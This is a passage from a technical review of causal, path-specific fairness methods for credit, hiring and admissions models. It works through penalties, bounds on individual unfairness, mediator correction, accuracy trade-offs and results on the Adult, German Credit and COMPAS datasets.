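2. Train a model that predicts repayment from sex, savings and years in work, with only the direct arrow from sex blocked.
3. Score each applicant with the second model, using the first model's predicted savings in place of actual savings.

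Sex and years in work must not interact in determining savings, but savings and years in work may now interact in determining repayment. More generally, Edström and colleagues outline a proof that only one variable after A on the blocked path needs to satisfy the cross-derivative condition or lie off the allowed path.

This procedure has a drawback that Chiappa and Gillam objected to in earlier methods. It predicts the same savings for two applicants with equally long careers, however much each has actually saved. The procedure also needs at least one allowed feature that predicts the blocked mediator.

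Grabowicz and colleagues apply their averaging method in the same sequence. In their example, a loan applicant's salary depends on job skills and race. A bank models salary, averages race out of that model, and uses the corrected salary in its model of interest rates, so that only skills affect the rate. They suggest that the applicant's employer may be better placed to make the correction, since it knows more about the applicant's skills.

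### Information that exempt features do not explain

Allowed features can also become proxies in combination. Dutta and colleagues give an example in which an employer hires programmers using two tests. The coding score equals A + U, where A is sex and U is ability, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The aptitude score equals U. The employer exempts the coding test, meaning it accepts any disparity the test explains. A model that subtracts the aptitude score from the coding score is left with A, so it hires purely by sex. Yet the only causal path from sex to the decision runs through the exempt test, so the model would pass a rule that allows this path.

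Holding weights at their original values would not reliably help here. The two tests together reveal sex exactly, so many combinations of weights on sex and the tests fit past decisions equally well.

Dutta and colleagues instead measure how much information the prediction gives about the attribute beyond what the exempt features explain. An obvious measure is conditional mutual information, the number of bits that the prediction reveals about sex once the coding score is known. But it can't distinguish the model that hires by sex from one that hires by ability:

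| Prediction | Conditional mutual information | Unique information |
|---|---|---|
| Ability (U) | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Sex (A) | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

Hiring by ability looks unfair on the first measure because of people with a coding score of 1. They have either A = 1 or U = 1 but not both, so learning their ability also reveals their sex. This information is synergistic, meaning that it appears only when two variables are combined. Unique information excludes synergistic information and counts only what the prediction reveals about sex that the coding score does not.

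Unique information can miss discrimination, however. Suppose an employer shows a job advertisement only to men with high coding scores and women with low ones. If half of each sex scores high, equal shares of men and women see the advertisement, so unique information is zero even though women with high scores never see it.

To catch such cases, Dutta and colleagues propose a causal measure that also accounts for hidden background factors. It meets six requirements. For example, it is zero when the attribute has no effect on the prediction, and it never increases when the employer exempts another feature. They prove that no measure computed from the observed data alone can meet all six. Their measure requires the true structural causal model, which an employer or lender will rarely have.

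For training, they therefore fall back on penalties based on correlations. One approximates unique information by treating the variables as jointly Gaussian. With one protected attribute, unique information is then

max(0, I(A; Ŷ) − I(A; M_E)),

where M_E is the exempt feature and I is mutual information, equal to −½ · log(1 − ρ²) for two variables with correlation ρ. The penalty applies only when the prediction is more strongly correlated with the attribute than the exempt feature is.

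This penalty would not correct the original savings example. If savings are exempt and are the only input, a score that gives 6 points per 1,000 saved has the same correlation with sex as one that gives 5. The penalty is zero for both, although the gap between men and women is 24 points with the first and 20 with the second. To prevent this amplification, a lender has to control the weight on savings, for example with Edström and colleagues' second penalty.

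## Does a zero average effect protect each individual?

Most of the penalties described so far limit an average effect. This average can be zero either because the blocked paths change nobody's decision or because they harm some applicants as much as they help others.

### How individual effects cancel

Suppose a lender's model counts part-time work against younger applicants, as a sign of insecure income, but in favour of older ones, many of whom have paid off their homes. Some applicants would work part-time if they were women but full-time if they were men. The lender blocks the path from sex through working hours to the decision. The table shows the decisions applicants would get with the hours they would work as men and with the hours they would work as women, if everything else stayed the same.

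| Applicants | Share | Decision with hours as a man | Decision with hours as a woman | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, part-time only as women | 10% | Approve | Reject | −1 |
| Older, part-time only as women | 10% | Reject | Approve | +1 |
| Others the model approves | 50% | Approve | Approve | 0 |
| Others the model rejects | 30% | Reject | Reject | 0 |

The approval rate is 60% whether or not the path is blocked, so the average mediated effect is zero and a penalty on it would not change the model. But blocking the path changes the decision for one applicant in five.

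The lender could discover this by measuring the effect separately by age. If half the applicants are younger, the effect is −0.20 among them and +0.20 among the rest. The definition of path-specific fairness in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) allows such checks. It requires that, within each group of people who share chosen characteristics, the approval rate stay the same when the protected attribute changes along the blocked paths.

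A lender can add a squared penalty for each group to the training loss, but smaller groups give noisier estimates. With ten equal groups, the standard error of each group's estimated effect is about three times that of the overall effect. Effects can also cancel out within a group, for example if the model treats part-time nurses and part-time drivers of the same age differently. To rule out all cancellation, the lender would have to know the effect on each person.

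### Why the individual effect is usually unknown

Penalising the average size of the effects, regardless of sign, would prevent positive and negative effects from cancelling out. But Chikahara and colleagues point out that this requires knowing the decision each person would receive under both values of the attribute, and the data show each person under only one.

Background factors put the woman with 7,000 in the savings example 2,000 above the women's average. If they would also put her 2,000 above the men's average, she would have 11,000 as a man. If whatever raises a woman's savings instead lowers a man's by the same amount, she would have 7,000 as a man too. When savings follow a bell curve of the same width for each sex, both assumptions produce the same data. At 5 points per 1,000 of savings, the effect on her score is 20 points under the first assumption and zero under the second,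 but the average effect is 20 points under both.

To get a single answer, researchers have to assume something about the equations. Chiappa and Gillam's method assumes that each feature equals some function of its causes plus an independent background term. Under that assumption, the woman would get 11,000.

In *PC-Fairness*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead calculate the range of values the effect could take. They define the effect along chosen paths for people who share a given set of recorded facts. When those facts include all of a person's features, they call the effect along the indirect paths individual indirect discrimination. This effect is still an average, but only over people with identical records.

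Their method sorts people into types according to how each variable would respond to its causes. If sex influences whether someone has a stable job, there are four types: people who would have one as either sex, as neither, only as a man or only as a woman. Nobody knows how common each type is, but the shares must reproduce the recorded data. The method finds the smallest and largest effects possible under any shares that do, so the bounds are as narrow as the data and the causal graph allow.

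In the earlier job example, 70% of men and 40% of women have stable jobs, and a stable job adds 0.4 to the score. Let t be the share of people who would have a stable job as women but not as men. The other shares are 0.3 + t (only as men), 0.4 − t (as either) and 0.3 − t (as neither), so t lies between 0 and 0.3. A woman without a stable job would have had one as a man with probability (0.3 + t)/0.6, which is between 50% and 100%. The path through jobs therefore lowers the scores of women without stable jobs by between 0.20 and 0.40 on average, and raises the scores of women with stable jobs by between 0 and 0.30 on average. The average over all women is a loss of 0.12 for every value of t.

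The number of types grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no feature with three yes-or-no causes has 2⁸ = 256 types, and one with ten causes has 2¹⁰²⁴. The approach therefore suits models with a few features that each take a few values. It also measures unfairness but does not train a fairer model.

### The probability of individual unfairness

Chikahara and colleagues wanted a training penalty that protects individuals without assuming a particular form for the equations. Let Y₀ be the decision a person would get if the attribute were 0, and Y₁ the decision if the blocked paths carried the value 1 while the allowed paths still carried 0. The probability of individual unfairness (PIU) is P(Y₀ ≠ Y₁), the share of people whose decision the blocked paths change. It is 20% for the lender in the first table. If the PIU is zero, the blocked paths change no one's decision, so there are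 no individual effects to cancel out in the average.

The PIU depends on how Y₀ and Y₁ occur together in the same person, which the data don't reveal. But the weighting method described earlier can estimate the two approval rates, p₀ = P(Y₀ = 1) and p₁ = P(Y₁ = 1). Chikahara and colleagues prove that

PIU ≤ 2 · [p₁(1 − p₀) + (1 − p₁)p₀].

The expression in brackets is what the PIU would be if the two decisions were independent. The proof has three steps:

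1. The share of people who go from rejection to approval can't exceed p₁ or 1 − p₀. The share who go the other way can't exceed p₀ or 1 − p₁. The PIU is therefore at most min(p₁, 1 − p₀) + min(p₀, 1 − p₁).
2. Swapping the two rates, or swapping approval and rejection, changes neither this limit nor the bound. It is therefore enough to check the case p₀ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − p₀, in which the limit is p₀ + p₁.
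3. The claim then reduces to p₀ + p₁ ≥ 4p₀p₁. Since p₀ + p₁ is at most 1, it is at least as large as its own square, and (p₀ + p₁)² = 4p₀p₁ + (p₀ − p₁)² ≥ 4p₀p₁.

They add the expression in brackets to the training loss as a penalty:

G = p₁(1 − p₀) + (1 − p₁)p₀.

An average-effect constraint such as Nabi and Shpitser's requires only that p₀ and p₁ be close to each other, so it always permits the point (0.5, 0.5). At that point, the model might approve the same half of the applicants in both cases, or it might reverse every decision, so the PIU could be anything from 0 to 1. G is 0.5 there, so requiring G to be at most 0.1 excludes this point. That limit leaves two small regions, one where both rates are at most 10% and one where both are at least 90%.

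### What the penalty mostly measures

Those two regions point to a serious problem. Let r be the average of the two rates and d = p₁ − p₀ their difference. Then

G = 2r(1 − r) + d²/2.

The second term is an ordinary squared penalty on the average effect. The first term depends on the average approval rate, not on the influence of the protected attribute. It is largest when that rate is 50% and zero only when the model rejects everyone or approves everyone.

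Suppose the lender in the job example uses its scores as approval probabilities and blocks both the direct path and the path through jobs. The approval rates are 0.68 for men and 0.46 for women, so G is 0.514. The first term contributes 0.490 of this and the gap only 0.024. G would fall only to 0.490 if the lender approved 57% of each sex, but it would fall to zero if the lender approved nobody.

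This bound guarantees a PIU of at most 5% only if the average of the two rates is below 1.3% or above 98.7%. The lender would have to refuse almost all loans or lend to nearly everyone, including most of the people it expects to default. A small λ avoids these extremes, but then the bound guarantees very little.

A tighter bound would not solve the problem. The limit in step 1 of the proof is tighter, but it still allows a PIU of 86% when both rates are 57%. If the two rates are equal and strictly between 0 and 1, some decisions could still be reversed, so any guarantee based on these rates alone must push them towards 0 or 1. A lender that used only features unaffected by sex would have a PIU of exactly zero, but it would still incur a penalty of 0.49 if it approved 57% of applicants.

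### Does the weighting prevent a constant decision?

In a later doctoral thesis, *Causal Inference for Scientific Discoveries and Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, Chikahara keeps the same penalty but argues that predictions need not become constant. The estimates of p₀ and p₁ are weighted averages, so training only has to control the predictions for people with large weights.

The argument fails for the group coded 0. In the hiring example, women are coded 0, and each woman's weight, 1/P(A=0 | q), is at least 1. So if women make up 40% of applicants and p₀ is 1%, the employer can hire at most 2.5% of the women.

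Men can have small weights if their strength is rare among women, so the model can still distinguish between strong men while rejecting nearly all women. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that women can lift 45 kilograms on average and men 65, with a standard deviation of 10. The department hires everyone who reaches a pass mark. It allows the path through strength and blocks the direct path and the path through number of children, which in this graph does not affect strength. The PIU is then zero at every pass mark, but G is not:

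| Pass mark | Women hired | Men hired | PIU | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 kg | 16% | 84% | 0 | 0.267 |
| 65 kg | 2% | 50% | 0 | 0.044 |
| 75 kg | 0.1% | 16% | 0 | 0.003 |

The job requires lifting 55 kilograms. Raising the pass mark to 75 kilograms cuts the penalty by about 99%, although there was no individual unfairness to remove and the department now hires almost no women. Lowering the mark until nearly every woman passes would also reduce the penalty. The prediction loss determines whether training raises or lowers the mark.

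In the thesis's experiments on census data, the penalised neural network predicted incomes correctly 75.4% of the time, barely better than the roughly 75% from predicting a low income for everyone. On simulated hiring data, it did far better than any constant decision could, so the penalty does not always lead to a constant decision at the penalty weights used in practice.

The simulation also made it possible to train with the true PIU as the penalty. With the same λ, accuracy was similar, and the PIU was 3.2%, compared with 6.0% for the bound. Chikahara concludes that the bound is an effective substitute, although it left almost twice as much unfairness. A comparison at one value of λ also doesn't show what happens as each penalty approaches zero. Of the two, only the true PIU can reach zero while decisions still vary.

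### Ways to let decisions vary

Other fairness criteria can also lead to constant decisions. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under one prominent definition of causal fairness, a college must admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

Counterfactual fairness shows how a constraint on averages can protect individuals. Suppose a college sees only each applicant's race and test score, and race influences the score. For applicants with a given race and score, the admission probability must equal the average probability they would have if their race were different. Consider the race and score with the highest admission probability. An average can equal the highest value only if every value in it does too, so these applicants must have the same probability under every score they might have had with another race. If any score could have turned into any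 other, the same reasoning shows that every applicant must have the same admission probability.

This college's decisions could vary if it had information that race does not influence. A lender could apply the same idea to the PIU penalty by computing p₀ and p₁ separately for each group of applicants with the same background characteristics, then averaging the values of G. It could then approve everyone in one group and reject everyone in another without a penalty. Within a group, however, the penalty would still push towards a single decision, even for applicants who differ greatly in an allowed mediator.

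*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* suggests building the predictor only from information that the blocked paths do not affect. This includes hidden factors inferred from the observed features, such as the part of a person's savings that is not due to sex. Such a predictor has a PIU of zero without making the same decision for everyone, but inferring the hidden factors requires the structural equations. If the lender assumes that the woman with 7,000 would have had 11,000 as a man when she would still have had 7,000, it will correct her savings for an effect that did not exist.

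A lender that can't justify such equations can still limit the average effect within groups large enough to measure. If its model has few features, it can also compute Wu and colleagues' bounds to see how much harm to individuals could still be consistent with its data.

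## How much accuracy does blocking a mediated effect cost?

Instead of penalising a mediated effect, a bank can delete the mediator from the model's inputs. It can also correct the mediator, giving each applicant the value they would have had as a member of a reference group. These methods can produce the same parity gap but lose very different amounts of accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether the lost accuracy is a real loss.

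### Deleting or correcting the mediator

The bank deletes savings by retraining the model without them. This requires no counterfactuals, but it discards all the information savings provide about an applicant, including how one woman differs from another. If sex or a proxy for it remains among the inputs, the retrained model can use it to recover the average difference between men and women.

Correction keeps the differences within each group. In a linear model, Chiappa (2019) does this in three steps:

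1. Subtract from the applicant's savings the amount that the savings equation predicts from sex and other causes. The remainder is the applicant's background term.
2. Recompute the savings with sex set to the reference value and the background term unchanged.
3. Recompute every later variable that savings influence, then predict from the corrected values.

The third step matters when a blocked mediator influences an allowed one. In a graph of census data, Chiappa blocks the influence of sex through marital status but allows its separate influence through education. Marital status also affects education, so a person's recorded education reflects some of the blocked influence and has to be corrected too.

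In a linear model, the corrected prediction is the ordinary prediction minus the path-specific effect. If both methods learn otherwise identical parameters, Nabi and Shpitser's constrained model subtracts the same effect, but it starts from the average prediction for people of the same sex and background.

For nonlinear models, Chiappa infers the background terms with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that summarises data in hidden variables. If the assumed equations are wrong, these hidden variables may still differ between men and women, in which case the correction removes only part of the influence. The training objective therefore penalises differences between the two groups' hidden variables, so the modeller again has to choose a penalty weight.

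Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, correct the data by rank. For example, a woman with more education than 60% of women is given the education level of a man with more education than 60% of men. Her salary is then ranked among those of women with her actual education, and she is given the salary of the same rank among men with her corrected education. Resolving variables keep their recorded values.

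Nobody can test whether people would keep their ranks. If they would not, the method corrects some individuals by the wrong amount. But as long as no feature is marked as resolving and the attribute has no causes in the graph, the corrected features still have the same distribution in both groups.

Correcting a yes-or-no mediator by rank involves randomness. In the earlier job example, 70% of men and 40% of women have stable jobs. With men as the reference group, the correction leaves women with stable jobs unchanged and gives each woman without one a 50% chance of being treated as if she had one. Two identical applicants could therefore get different scores, unless the bank averages each applicant's score over the possible outcomes.

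Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, avoid such random switches. They use optimal transport, which turns one group's distribution into another's with as little total change as possible, to move the mediators one at a time in the order of the causal graph, and they represent categories as probabilities. They warn that without further assumptions, such as no unmeasured confounding, the result describes differences between groups, not effects of the attribute. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) applies transport to the strict form of *counterfactual fairness*, which blocks every path. It derives a formula for the fair predictor with the smallest error, assuming that predictions are bounded and vary continuously.

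### The cost in a linear example

Suppose A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and

M = A + e

Y = A + 2M + u

where e and u are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. The direct path is allowed and the path through M is blocked. Every model below has a fitted intercept, and the excess error is the increase in mean squared error over the unconstrained model.

| Model | Formula | Parity gap | Excess error |
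|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | A + 2M | 3 | 0 |
| M deleted, A refitted | 3A | 3 | 4 |
| M deleted, A's coefficient held at 1 | 1 + A | 1 | 5 |
| M corrected to its value at A = 0 | 1 + A + 2(M − A) | 1 | 1 |

Deleting M and refitting is the worst choice. The coefficient on A rises from 1 to 3, so the gap stays the same, while the model loses the individual information in 2e, which has a variance of 4. Holding A's coefficient at 1 reduces the gap to 1, but the model then also loses the blocked influence 2A, which has a variance of 1, so the mean squared error rises by 5 in total.

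Correction reaches the same gap with an accuracy loss of 1, because it removes 2A but keeps 2e. In this example, blocking the mediated effect accounts for only one-fifth of the accuracy loss of 5, and discarding the information in M about individuals accounts for the rest.

A bank that corrects M before training must also correct the labels. The recorded label is Y = 3A + 2e + u, so a model trained on A and the corrected mediator e learns 3A + 2e, and the gap is 3 again. Plečko and Meinshausen point out that leaving A out of the inputs may not prevent this, because an allowed feature can act as a proxy for A, so they correct the labels too.

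Correction also requires each applicant's value of A, which a US lender cannot use when A is race or sex. The lender could instead leave A out and halve the weight on M, which gives the formula 1 + M. This formula also has a gap of 1, with an accuracy loss of 2, but the whole gap is a mediated effect.

### Why a penalty would reject the corrected model

The corrected model can be rewritten as 1 − A + 2M. For a penalty that measures effects on this function, the mediated effect would be 2, the same as in the unconstrained model, and the direct effect would be −1.

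If only M responds to the change in A, M rises by 1 and the score rises by 2. If only the model's input A changes, the score gains 1 from the allowed direct influence and loses 2 from the correction. The correction cancels the mediated influence, but the penalty counts the correction as a direct effect because the correction uses A as an input.

If a bank added a mediated-effect penalty to a corrected model, the penalty would therefore push the weight on M towards zero and lose the information that the correction was meant to keep. The bank should instead treat the corrected mediator as the feature and check that A no longer influences it.

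However, the penalty's accounting has some justification. Two people with the same M get scores that differ by 1 because of A. If A is sex, the person with the lower score could call this disparate treatment, and a court may not accept the defence that the correction offsets an advantage elsewhere.

The accuracy loss of 5 applies to models that only add up weighted inputs. A fully flexible model could bring the mediated effect to 0 and keep the direct effect at 1, as Plečko and Bareinboim define them, with a loss of about 2.2. But among people with A = 1, its score would fall as M rises to about 0, and then increase. About 15% of that group would be in the range where a lower M earns a higher score. The model would satisfy the constraint on the averages, but few banks could defend this scoring to a customer.

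### Dividing the cost among the paths

Plečko and Bareinboim offer a way to divide the total cost among the effects that a bank removes. The path-specific excess loss is the increase in prediction loss when one more effect is removed. Its size depends on which effects have already gone, as the linear example shows:

| Effects removed | Parity gap | Excess error, M deleted | Excess error, M corrected |
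|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mediated | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 6.25 | 2.25 |

In the second row, M keeps its weight of 2 and needs neither deletion nor correction. With deletion, removing the direct effect adds 0.25 to the squared error when done first and 1.25 when done second. The second increase is larger because the two effects push in the same direction, and doubling the missing influence more than doubles the squared error.

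Plečko and Bareinboim get a single figure for each effect by averaging over all possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. The direct effect's share is (0.25 + 1.25)/2 = 0.75 and the mediated effect's share is (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5, which add up to the total of 6.25.

The linear example in their paper fits no intercept, and its formula mistakenly halves the term for the product of the two effects. With the numbers used here, the printed formula gives a total of 7.5, but the correct total without intercepts is 8.5.

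They then divide the average reduction in the parity gap by the average excess loss, and call the result the causal fairness-utility ratio. With deletion, the ratio is 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 for the direct effect and 2/5.5 ≈ 0.36 for the mediated effect, so removing the direct effect appears to reduce the gap much more per unit of excess loss. With correction, the average excess loss attributed to the mediated effect is only (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, and both ratios are 1.33. A low ratio may therefore arise because the blocking method adds more loss than necessary, rather than because blocking the path requires a large loss.

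Averaging can also mislead a bank that plans to remove only one effect, so the bank should use the ratio for that removal alone. For example, removing only the direct effect reduces the gap by 1 and accuracy by 0.25, a ratio of 4. The averaged ratio is much lower because it also includes the case where the mediated effect has already been removed.

Each combination of removed effects also needs its own model, so three effects require eight models and ten require 1,024. The ratio depends on the causal graph as well. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) applies the ratio to heart-failure data, using several graphs that algorithms inferred from the records.

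Plečko and Bareinboim tested their method on 2018 US census data, imagining a government that wants to set salaries for new employees. The protected attribute is sex, and the mediators are marital and family status, education, and work-related information. They treated age, race and nationality as confounders. They trained a neural network for each combination of effects, using the squared penalties described earlier, and measured the error in predicting the logarithm of salary.

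Removing an effect never reduced the error, and removing the indirect effect increased it more than removing the direct or spurious effect. Removing either the direct or the indirect effect substantially narrowed the gap between men and women, but removing the direct effect narrowed it most relative to the added error. In the paper's scenario, the government chooses the model with only the direct effect removed. That choice is reasonable if the mediators are legitimate grounds for pay, but this ratio cannot show whether they are. The large increase in error from removing the indirect effect may be partly due to the method, since penalties on a fitted function can discard information about individuals that a correction would keep.

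### Does there have to be a trade-off?

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension when fairness is defined causally. They note that other researchers have found negligible trade-offs in practice or argued that there need not be any. Much of this disagreement disappears once the fairness criterion, the data and the labels are specified.

A constrained predictor cannot be more accurate than the best unconstrained one on the population that the training data come from, because the unconstrained one is chosen from a larger set that includes every constrained predictor. With squared error the best predictor is unique, so any constraint that it violates reduces accuracy. When a model is trained on a finite sample, however, a constraint can improve accuracy on new data by reducing overfitting, much as ordinary regularisation does.

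Studies that find no trade-off between accuracy and fairness often use criteria such as equal error rates across groups. A perfect predictor always meets that criterion, so enforcing it can reduce accuracy only slightly when the data predict the outcome well. But if sex influences repayment through savings, a perfect predictor of repayment reproduces that influence, so better data will not remove the conflict between accuracy and blocking that path.

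*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) proves that the smallest increase in error needed for perfect counterfactual fairness depends entirely on how strongly the label depends on the attribute. In the linear example, changing A from 0 to 1 changes Y by 3 in total, and A has a variance of 1/4. The best possible counterfactually fair predictor for these labels is 1.5 + 2e, and its excess error is 3² × 1/4 = 2.25.

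According to *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), a model can reduce the trade-off by suppressing only the unfair paths. This holds in the linear example, where correcting the mediated effect raises the error by 1 and removing all influence raises it by 2.25. But it depends on the direct and mediated effects having the same sign. If Y were −2A + 2M + u instead, the two effects would cancel, and the unconstrained model would already be counterfactually fair. Blocking only the path through M would then raise the error by 1 and open a gap of 2 against people with A = 1.

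A bank can also remove only part of an effect. *CausalPre* (2025), a method that corrects training data, has a variant that mixes the original and fair distributions in proportions the user chooses. In the linear example, subtracting A/2 from M instead of A narrows the gap from 3 to 2 and raises the error by 0.25. Subtracting the other half narrows the gap by the same amount but raises the error by another 0.75, three times as much.

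### Accuracy against biased labels

All these drops in accuracy are measured against the recorded labels. If discrimination has shaped those labels, a model that predicts them less accurately may not be a worse model.

In the linear example, suppose the right label for each person is the one they would have had without A's influence on M, which is A + 2e + u. The corrected model, with its intercept refitted, predicts these labels as well as any model can, while the unconstrained model has an excess error of 1. This reverses the ranking under the recorded labels, where the corrected model had an excess error of 1, even though the differences between applicants' predictions within each model are unchanged.

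In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) base this argument on a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. They simulated 25 credit datasets for the real world and 25 for the fair one. They then fitted boosted trees to the real-world training data, with increasingly heavy penalties on the parity gap. As the penalty increased, the models became less accurate on real-world test data and more accurate on fair-world data.

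Nobody has labels from the fair world for real applicants, so Leininger and colleagues tested two methods that approximate those labels, including Plečko and Meinshausen's rank-based correction. Accuracy again rose with fairness in the simulation and on mortgage applications from Wisconsin.

These results show that the argument is consistent, but not that the recorded labels were wrong. Both methods remove the attribute's influence from the test labels, so a model with a smaller parity gap should match the altered labels better, even if the original labels were perfectly accurate. Showing that the original labels were biased requires other evidence, such as a comparison of arrests with surveys of offending or an audit of past loan decisions.

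What the label records also matters. In the mortgage data, it is whether the lender approved the application. If past lenders discriminated, a fair model should depart from their decisions. The case is different when the label is whether the borrower repaid. A woman with 7,000 in savings may have less than she would have had as a man, and the reason may be unjust. But if she loses her job, she has 7,000 to make her payments with, not the 11,000 in her corrected record. If lower savings lead to more defaults, a bank that corrects them will lose money, and some of the borrowers it meant to help will end up with loans they can't repay. Society may decide that the bank or someone else should bear that cost, but calling the label biased does not remove it.

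*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) gives a firmer result for some kinds of bias. It considers training data that are a biased selection from a population in which the label and the protected attribute are unrelated. Under certain conditions on the selection, the best counterfactually fair predictor on the biased data is also the most accurate predictor in the whole population. There are no such simple conditions when the labels themselves contain errors, as they do when arrests are used to measure reoffending, so the result does not help there.

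### What the dominance result shows

Nilforoshan and colleagues study the consequences of decisions rather than the accuracy of predictions. They imagine a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants. Its stakeholders all care about how many students graduate and how diverse the class is, but they differ in how they weigh the two. They agree on how to rank applicants of the same race and on which applicants are worth admitting at all. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy within the admissions limit that every stakeholder prefers.

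The central theorem is that, for almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is strongly dominated. "Almost every" means that a population drawn at random from any smooth distribution of possibilities has zero probability of being an exception.

The reason is that an undominated policy must have a cut-off for each race and admit everyone above it. With two races, once the college chooses one cut-off, the number of available places determines the other. But path-specific fairness has to hold separately for each group of applicants with given characteristics, and a single choice will satisfy all of those conditions only by coincidence.

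Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 simulated applicants. In the simulation, race influences educational opportunities, which influence test scores, and the college blocks the effect of race along that path. If fairness has to hold for each combination of race and test score, the college can only admit applicants by lottery, for the reason given earlier. Other policies would produce more graduates and a more diverse class, so the rule can harm the group it was designed to protect.

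The result is a weaker argument against the penalties described earlier, because the theorem requires fairness to hold exactly and in at least two groups of applicants. It does not cover a limit on a single average effect across all applicants, or a limit that allows a tolerance such as 0.01. For instance, the college could admit the same share of each race, choosing the highest scorers from each. In the simulated population, this policy makes the average effect of race along all paths zero, and no other policy produces both more graduates and more diversity.

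The policies that dominate also use race openly, with a different cut-off for each group. Such a policy would be unlawful for a US lender, so the theorem does not show that a fair policy is dominated by one the lender could adopt.

The theorem also assumes that stakeholders judge a policy only by its results. Someone who thinks it wrong for a culturally biased test to decide who gets a place may accept fewer graduates to prevent it, and the theorem doesn't cover that view. It does show that path-specific fairness is an unreliable way to increase diversity or graduation rates. A college that wants those outcomes should aim for them directly, as Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend.

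They also describe a case in which the lottery is not required. If race changes every applicant's test score by the same amount, the college can set cut-offs that differ by that amount, and the policy is fair to each individual without ignoring the scores. Setting these cut-offs is equivalent to correcting the scores. In the linear example, A shifts M by the same amount for everyone if each person's e stays the same when A changes. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, because race probably affects people's scores differently. If they are right, the accuracy loss from correcting M is still only 1 and a gap of 1 still remains, but the correction is too large for some people and too small for others, and we cannot tell from the data who they are.

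## What do experiments on public tabular datasets show?

Researchers have tested most of these methods on the same three public datasets. Adult contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants and labels each as a good or bad risk. COMPAS is named after a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores and criminal records for more than 11,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and researchers use them to predict who will reoffend within two years.

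The accuracy figures mean little without the share of the more common class. About 76% of the people in Adult have the lower income, 70% of the German applicants are good risks, and 53% of the defendants in Edström and colleagues' version of COMPAS did not reoffend. A rule that always predicts the more common class would reach these accuracies. It would also have no parity gap, and the protected attribute would have no effect along any path, because everyone would get the same prediction.

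The table compares the main results with that rule. Each study measures effects in its own units. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffends above a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Data | Study | Blocked influence | Model | Accuracy, before → after (%) | Effect, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Always "low income" | All | None | 76 | 0 |
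| Adult | Nabi and Shpitser | Sex: direct and through marital status | Logistic regression | 82 → 72 | Odds ratio 3.16 → 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Adult | Zhang, Wu and Wu | Same | Support vector machine | Not given → 80.5 | Direct 0.025 → 0.023, mediated 0.175 → 0.041 |
| Adult | Chiappa | Same | Variational autoencoder | 82.7 → about 78 | Not measured |
| Adult | Chikahara and colleagues, average-effect constraint | Same | Neural network | 83.2 → 81.2 | Average near 0 |
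| Adult | Chikahara and colleagues, individual penalty | Same | Neural network | 83.2 → 75.2 | Average near 0 |
| Adult | Di Stefano and colleagues | Sex: direct | Boosted trees | 85 → 83 | Parity gap 0.10 → 0.06 |
| German | Always "good risk" | All | None | 70 | 0 |
| German | Chiappa | Sex: direct and through savings, checking account and housing | Variational autoencoder | 76.0 → 76.0 | Not measured |
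| German | Chikahara and colleagues, average-effect constraint | Same | Neural network | 81.0 → 78.0 | Average near 0 |
| German | Chikahara and colleagues, individual penalty | Same | Neural network | 81.0 → 75.0 | Average near 0 |
| COMPAS | Always "will not reoffend" | All | None | 53 | 0 |
| COMPAS | Nabi and Shpitser | Race: direct | Bayesian regression trees | 67.8 → 66.4 | Odds ratio 1.3 → 0.95 to 1.05 |
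| COMPAS | Edström and colleagues | Race, sex and age: direct | Neural network | 69 → 66 | Derivatives 0.60 → 0.06 |
| COMPAS | Plečko and Bareinboim | Race: mediated | Neural network | AUROC lower by about 12% | Parity gap lower by about 5% |

### Income in the Adult data

Most of the work on the Adult dataset uses a causal graph that Nabi and Shpitser drew. In this graph, sex influences marital status, education and work. Marital status also influences education and work, and all three of these mediators influence income. Age and nationality are background characteristics. The blocked paths are the direct path from sex to income and every path that begins sex → marital status, including those that continue through education or work.

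In the unconstrained model, a woman's odds of a high income would be 3.16 times as high if her sex and marital status were what they would be for a man. Limiting that ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%, four points below the accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone. Dropping sex from the inputs kept accuracy at 82% but did not remove the influence of sex through marital status.

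Chiappa reran the method to find the source of the ten-point loss of accuracy. The first limit on the effect was 3.7, which changed nothing because the unconstrained effect in this version of the data was 3.64. Accuracy was already down to 73.8%, compared with 82.7% for a model that used each person's actual features. Tightening the limit to 1.05 lowered accuracy by only another 0.4 points. Almost all of the loss came from averaging over marital status, education and work, which leaves only sex, age and nationality to predict from.

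Chikahara and colleagues limited the same kind of average effect in a neural network that scores people on all their features. Accuracy fell by two points instead of ten, and the average effect on the test data was close to zero. The accuracy lost by blocking these paths on Adult therefore depends far more on how the model makes its predictions than on the limit.

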